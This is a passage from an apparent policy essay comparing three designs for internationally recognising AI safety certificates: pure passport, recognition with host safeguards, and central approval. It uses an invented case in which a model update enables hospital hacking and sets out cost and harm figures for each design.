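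Any state that recognised a foreign certificate would face the same difficulty as the committee, because it would receive the assessor's conclusion without all the evidence. The assessor can partly remedy this by stating whether the redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, though the reader still has to trust METR on this.

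Regulators could go further by sharing evidence confidentially. Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which receives secret intelligence about nuclear sites. It limits access to a few staff, makes them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishes leaks. A similar arrangement could let a British regulator read what Anthropic won't publish, though the company might reasonably fear leaks if fifty governments had the same right.

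OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible when the details would help attackers, but for mutual recognition to be safe, host regulators would need to know about the problems during that delay.

These arrangements are also voluntary. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But an assessor that needs the developer's permission to enter its building also depends on the developer to invite it back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

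### One update under three designs

Suppose Sandmark certifies Pellworth's model on 1 March, after testing it as a chat service. On 1 June Pellworth releases an update that is better at long programming tasks. On 1 July a government laboratory in Corland, an invented host state, connects the updated model to a common security tool and finds that the model can then break into hospital computers without expert help.

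Criminals have found this out too. In this example, their attacks cause €2m of harm a day across fifty host states, a tenth of it in Corland. The harm starts on 1 July and continues until regulators suspend the update. Pellworth can obey a suspension order because it runs the model on its own computers. If it had released the weights, no authority could recall them.

| | Pure passport | Recognition with host safeguards | Central approval |
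|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about the update | Sandmark, if its rules require it | Sandmark and every host, on release | The central authority, before release |
| Whom Corland tells about the danger | Sandmark | Pellworth, Sandmark and the other hosts | The central authority |
| Who can suspend sales | Sandmark, everywhere | Each host, in its own territory | The central authority, everywhere |
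| Who pays for testing | Pellworth pays Sandmark | Pellworth pays Sandmark; hosts fund their own checks | All developers, through a levy |
| Assumed time to suspension | 60 days | 5 days in Corland, 20 elsewhere | 15 days |
| Harm in all hosts | €120m | €37m | €30m |
| Harm in Corland | €12m | €1m | €3m |

Under a pure passport, Corland can only send its findings to Sandmark and wait. Sandmark has to obtain the records from Pellworth, repeat the tests and decide whether to suspend a client. Malta's crypto firm similarly kept its right to operate across the EU while other regulators reviewed its licence. Pellworth pays for the new tests, but the hospitals bear their own losses unless a court awards them compensation.

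Host safeguards let Corland act before any dispute is settled, as port inspectors do when they detain a certified ship. All fifty states suffer harm for the first five days, which costs €10m. The other 49 suffer for 15 more days at €1.8m a day, which adds €27m. Pellworth loses sales of the update, but it can put customers back on the March version, which Sandmark's certificate still covers. For this to work, each certificate must identify an exact version, and hosts must be able to check which version Pellworth is running. If Sandmark thinks Corland is wrong, a joint panel could settle the dispute, as European data protection regulators do jointly when some of them disagree with Ireland's regulator.

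Under central approval, Pellworth submits the update to the authority before releasing it. The authority might still miss the danger, because it appears only when someone adds the security tool. Once Corland reports the danger, a single order protects all fifty countries, but Corland has to wait for that order.

The authority may take longer than the assumed 15 days to decide. If it took four months, as the EU's AI Office may when a national authority asks it to act, the harm would reach about €240m, twice the harm under the slow passport.

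### Cost, speed, capture and small states

Some form of recognition is clearly worth having. If a full assessment costs €4m and each of the fifty hosts requires its own, assessing Pellworth's update costs €200m. Under a pure passport, it costs €4m. Suppose host safeguards add €300,000 of checks in each country, bringing the total to €19m, while a central authority would need €10m in all. Either arrangement would still save at least 90% of the €200m.

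These figures also give the best case for a pure passport. Host safeguards cost €15m more per version than a pure passport and save €83m if an emergency like this one happens, so they save money overall only if more than about 18% of versions cause such an emergency. With a careful home regulator, the share could be much lower, and a pure passport would then be the cheapest design as well as the quickest way to release an update.

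That argument assumes that Sandmark would stay careful even if no host could refuse its certificates, although it would then have little reason to be careful. Emergencies could also do far more harm than the argument assumes. If they did ten times as much, host safeguards would be worthwhile even if fewer than 2% of versions caused an emergency.

The case for central approval is strongest when a danger threatens every country at once. Developers can't shop for a more lenient authority and, as in the Gujarat experiment, common funding, here through a levy, keeps the assessor from depending on any one client. But developers and powerful governments would have only one body to lobby, and its mistakes would apply everywhere. If the authority takes 60 days to correct itself after wrongly dismissing a warning, then on the figures above, central approval causes more expected harm than host safeguards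 when the authority dismisses more than about 8% of genuine warnings.

Approval before release also delays updates. If the authority takes three weeks to approve each quarterly update, customers spend twelve weeks a year using an older version. Some updates would fix security flaws, so an emergency approval route would be essential.

Host safeguards are harder for a developer to capture, because the developer would have to win over many regulators. But a government could suspend a foreign model to protect a domestic rival, and a small host might not dare to suspend a model that its hospitals and banks rely on. Hadfield and Clark expect each developer to lobby countries to accept its existing assessor.

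Recognition with host safeguards seems the best of the three for advanced AI at present. Regulators have no settled tests to base a pure passport on, and no global authority exists to give central approval. The weakest point in the Corland example is the 15 days the other 49 countries wait. If they agreed to copy an emergency suspension automatically for a short period, total harm would fall to €10m. A mistaken or protectionist suspension would also spread, so Corland should have to publish its reasons and let the joint panel lift the order within days.

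Small states would earn the most from a pure passport, since a single office could approve models for the whole world. Under host safeguards they could still compete, but they would have to earn other countries' trust. Malta's drug inspectors did so, and the American regulator recognised them before Germany's. Sandmark might do better to specialise in one kind of test than to approve entire models.

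Small states are also hosts, and many could not afford a laboratory like Corland's. They could share one, or follow the suspensions of a country they trust. Trager and colleagues propose letting a state ask the international organisation to monitor its companies directly, while keeping the power to punish them. They cite Kyrgyzstan, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training after an international aviation audit in 2016.
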